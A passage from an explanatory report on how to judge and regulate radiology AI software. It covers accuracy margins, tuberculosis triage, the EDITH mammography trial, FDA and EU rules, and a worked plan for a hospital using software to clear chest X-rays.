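That gain appears only if radiologists spend the time saved on more useful readings. German programmes already read every mammogram twice, so the time would have to go to other scans or other countries, and a hospital might instead employ fewer radiologists. The benefit would also go to people other than the women whose cancers the software missed.

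The losses that a margin allows can also add up over successive products. Suppose radiologists find 85% of cases of an abnormality and a hospital accepts software that is up to 5 percentage points worse. If each new product only has to come within 5 points of the last one, sensitivity could fall to 70% after three generations, even if every product passes its test. Statisticians call this biocreep. A hospital can prevent it by comparing every version with the original human standard on a stored set of scans whose outcomes are known. It needs to build that set while radiologists are still reading everything.

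### The case for weaker software where nobody reads the scan

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), the paper on the Swedish survey, argues that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it widens access to care. Tuberculosis screening is a clear example, because many places with a lot of tuberculosis have X-ray machines but few people to read the images. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence, that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis.

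An X-ray in such a programme decides who gets a sputum test, which is more accurate but more expensive. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have tuberculosis and a clinic can afford about 3,050 sputum tests. If it picks people at random, it will find about 30 cases. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind, would flag 3,060 people, including 90 with the disease. Software that found only 75% of cases at the same specificity would still lead the clinic to 75, two and a half times as many as random testing. (This assumes that the sputum test is always right.)

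The WHO endorsed software that its reviewers judged to perform about as well as human readers. But the argument for using software in a clinic with no reader doesn't depend on that similarity.

The strongest objection is that it may be wrong to compare the software with having no reader at all. A radiologist elsewhere could read the X-rays over the internet, and a government that has bought software may feel less pressure to train readers. A false normal result can also do more harm than no result. In the example, software with a sensitivity of 75% would give a normal result to 25 of the 100 people with tuberculosis, and some of them might ignore a cough that would otherwise have brought them back. Software designed to detect only tuberculosis also would not report a lung tumour on the same image. Weaker software therefore seems justified where the clinic has no other reader, patients know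 which disease the software checks for, and those who stay ill can return. The clinic should test the software again when a human reader becomes available.

### The case for comparing whole care pathways

Some researchers think comparing the software's accuracy with a radiologist's is the wrong test, because what happens after the image is read also affects patients. Two studies described earlier support this view. Arbitration removed most of the AI system's advantage in Warren and colleagues' study, and faster reports in LungIMPACT did not lead to faster diagnoses.

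The British EDITH trial compares pathways. According to the trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 screening centres plan to include 660,000 women. Each clinic day goes at random to one of three arms:

- Two human experts read each mammogram, as now.
- One human expert reads each mammogram, and AI takes the place of the second reader.
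- AI reads first. One expert reads mammograms with a low score and two read those with a high score. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Humans make the final decision in every arm of the trial. If the software can't read a woman's mammogram, she gets ordinary double reading, but the researchers still count her in the arm she was assigned to. Counting her this way makes the result closer to what a national programme would achieve. The researchers will also measure arbitration workload and cost, which a comparison of accuracy leaves out.

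The trial aims to detect at least one more cancer per 1,000 women with at most two more recalls per 1,000. The recall limit is strict. In GEMINI, the extra review found about one more cancer per 1,000 women but led to five more recalls, so it would have met the cancer target and exceeded the recall limit. With 220,000 women in each arm, chance could shift the difference in recalls by about 1 per 1,000, so a pathway could be sure of passing only if it measured fewer than about 1 extra recall per 1,000. If it also found one more cancer per 1,000, almost none of the extra recalls could be false alarms. The surveyed women who would accept 500 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer might find this limit too cautious.

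The wording of the detection test is ambiguous. Taken literally, it requires the trial to show a gain of at least 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. Software that truly added 1.4 per 1,000, as in MASAI, would pass that test less than a third of the time. If the researchers only have to show some gain, it would almost certainly pass. They will also do the main analysis before counting interval cancers, so the first results can't show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

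Trials like this are slow compared with how quickly software changes. EDITH plans to enrol women until November 2028. Each centre uses one product, and the researchers will compare the products by running them on stored mammograms, which is still a reader-against-reader test.

Pathway trials are also too small to compare detection rates for rare abnormalities. About 22 women in each arm of EDITH would have a type of cancer that is present in 1 in 10,000. If the programme found 18 of these cancers in one arm and 11 in another, chance could easily explain the difference. Pathway trials are the best evidence on common cancers, workload and recalls, but rare abnormalities still need a separate test on collected cases.

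### What authorities require in late 2026

In the United States, most imaging software reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For some types of software that help radiologists detect or diagnose disease, the rules also call for evidence that readers perform better with it than without it, as ACR (2026) notes in a letter to the agency. The rules don't require such software to outperform radiologists on its own.

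The company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from this review if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar product. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. It noted that over several years it had initially put every application in one product category on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. The company had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a product less safe. The FDA replied that a radiologist often can't know whether the software is right about a particular patient before it leads to a wrong diagnosis. This is especially true for rare findings, since a radiologist may see too few cases to notice a pattern.

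The ACR letter suggests that the FDA could stop requiring that software improve readers' performance, and assess the software's own accuracy instead, if only doctors who can read the images unaided may use it. That seems a mistake, because the software's accuracy alone wouldn't show whether radiologists dismiss its correct flags, as the arbitrators did in Warren and colleagues' study, or search less carefully when it flags nothing.

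The FDA has also given its "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but doesn't allow Aidoc to sell the product.

The European Union's medical device rules don't require software to outperform radiologists or reach a minimum sensitivity. The manufacturer must show that the product's benefits outweigh its risks, have an independent body check the evidence, and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. Vara's software is certified to clear mammograms without a radiologist reading every image. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, which people can provide by monitoring a system and stopping it if necessary, without checking each result. The European Society of Radiology's *Guiding AI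 in radiology* introduces a statement on what the act means for radiology, including gaps and uncertainties that the society sees in the act.

American hospitals also have guidance from the American College of Radiology (ACR), whose council approved a practice parameter in 2026, a guideline on how hospitals should choose, test and monitor imaging AI. The ACR says the guideline is not a legal standard of care. It describes a qualified user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the software. The ACR asks each hospital to test software on local data against measures that the hospital chooses for itself in advance. The ACR will also accredit hospitals that use AI, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

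The College also runs a monitoring registry, Assess-AI, which compares the software's results with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports (ACR, 2026). This can reveal a sudden change at one hospital, but when the software and the radiologist miss the same abnormality, the registry counts it as agreement. If the software reported scans without a radiologist, there would be no report to compare its results with.

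### What radiologists' societies said in 2020 and say now

In 2020 the chairs of the ACR and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the FDA to oppose autonomous AI in radiology. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they gave two reasons: published research suggested that such software often did poorly on varied groups of patients, and there was no clear way to ensure that it kept working over time. They wrote that AI must be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces, which includes using the available context and noticing secondary findings.

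That standard would require software to match radiologists at everything they do, so software that looks for ten findings would fail however well it detected them. The chairs did support one autonomous use, software that measures conditions such as emphysema or osteoporosis on scans taken for other reasons. They argued that radiologists often find these conditions but that the results go unnoticed in the report. This resembles the argument for using software where nobody reads the scan, because here nobody acts on the finding.

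The societies have since become more open to autonomous use. According to RSNA, a later joint statement by several societies suggests how to assess whether a tool is suitable for it. In comments to the US health department, RSNA (2026) wrote that software that identifies normal scans may offer substantial value, provided it meets high standards of sensitivity, transparency and monitoring. RSNA still wants AI to support physicians, not replace them. In a letter opposing Harrison.ai's petition, RSNA (2026) warned that AI can fail silently, through missed findings and delayed diagnoses.

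Other societies put more weight on supervision. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists asks its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* proposes a national system for monitoring AI after hospitals start using it, and a national discussion of who is liable for its mistakes.

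### A worked decision for one hospital

Suppose a hospital in a country that allows autonomous triage reads 50,000 chest X-rays a year for general practitioners and wants software to clear some of them. The numbers here are invented but close to those in the British studies. Doctors diagnose lung cancer within a year after 300 of the X-rays (0.6%). Radiologists had reported something suspicious on 240 of those 300.

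**Name the role.** The same software can have very different effects, depending on what the hospital uses it for.

| What the software does | Human reading it displaces | Most cancers it could add a year | Most it could lose a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks X-rays after the radiologist | None | 60 | 0, if radiologists stay as careful |
| Clears some X-rays alone | The radiologist's reading of those X-rays | 0 | 240 |
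| Reads every X-ray instead of the radiologist | The radiologist's reading of all X-rays | 60 | 240 |
| Reads X-rays that nobody reads now | None | 300 | 0, apart from false reassurance |

This hospital wants the software to clear X-rays alone, so it can't hope for extra cancers and should ask how many it would lose.

The relevant human standard is how ordinary radiologists perform on an ordinary working day, since the software would displace them. A panel of chest specialists would set too high a standard. Testing the hospital's own radiologists might also be misleading, since the Boston radiologists did much better in a test session than at work.

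The hospital takes its measurements at clinical prevalence. It matches a year of X-rays to the cancer registry and finds that radiologists reported 240 of 300 cancers, a sensitivity of 80% (95% confidence interval about 75% to 84%). It also runs the software silently on every X-ray for a few months and finds that the software would clear 20%, or 10,000 a year. An enriched case set would give the wrong share cleared because it contains too few normal X-rays.

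Before testing an automated reader, the hospital has to decide how many extra readings it would do to find one more cancer. If it would do up to 2,000, a system that saves 10,000 readings a year could miss at most 5 more cancers a year than radiologists do, a margin of about 2% of the 240 they now report.

The hospital then collects old X-rays on which radiologists had reported a cancer, leaving out any that the company used to set the threshold. If the software clears none of 150, or at most two of 315, the true share of such X-rays it would clear is probably below 2%. Sixteen months of records would supply 315. If the software clears two of those, the best estimate is that it would miss 1.5 cancers a year that radiologists would have reported, or one for every 6,600 readings saved.

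The hospital could use some of that time to look again at X-rays that the software flagged and the radiologist reported as normal. In LungIMPACT, nearly a tenth of the lung cancers were in patients with such X-rays, which would be about 28 a year here. Not all of the flags would point to the cancer, and the radiologists might have to review up to 15,000 X-rays. But even if the second look found only a quarter of the 28, the hospital would detect more cancers than it does now. Using the software both to clear scans without a radiologist and to check the radiologists' normal reports might therefore be better than using it for only one of these tasks.

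**Rare findings need a separate check.** Suppose 1 in 10,000 of these X-rays shows a collapsed lung, which needs urgent care. The hospital sees five a year and would need 30 years to collect 150. It could pool cases with 30 similar hospitals. Until it has enough cases, it could stop the software from clearing X-rays when the general practitioner's request mentions sudden chest pain or breathlessness. This would save less time, but it would give the software a little of the context a radiologist would use.

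The hospital can plan to check for misses once the software is in use by matching the X-rays the software cleared to later cancer diagnoses. Most of the matches will be cancers that a radiologist would also have missed. If the software clears 15 of the 60 cancers that radiologists miss, the hospital will find about 16 or 17 matches a year, and a radiologist would have reported only one or two of them. To identify those, the hospital can mix the matched X-rays with normal ones and have a radiologist read them all without knowing which are which.

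One hospital would see too few avoidable misses to notice a change, but eight similar hospitals together would expect 12 a year. If they treated 19 or more in a year as a warning sign, they would get a false alarm in about 4% of years and notice a doubling of the rate within a year about 87% of the time. The misses would be counted late, because a cancer that nobody reports on the X-ray can take months to diagnose, as in LungIMPACT.

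For faster warnings, the hospital can test every new version of the software on the stored X-rays of cancers and the pooled X-rays of collapsed lungs before using it. Software doesn't remember the cases as a radiologist would, so the hospital can reuse the same set each time, as long as the company hasn't trained on it. Stored X-rays can't reveal a problem with a new X-ray machine, so the hospital also needs to watch the share of X-rays that the software clears each month. Before the launch, it should decide which results would make it go back to having radiologists read every X-ray, and it should keep enough radiologists to do that.
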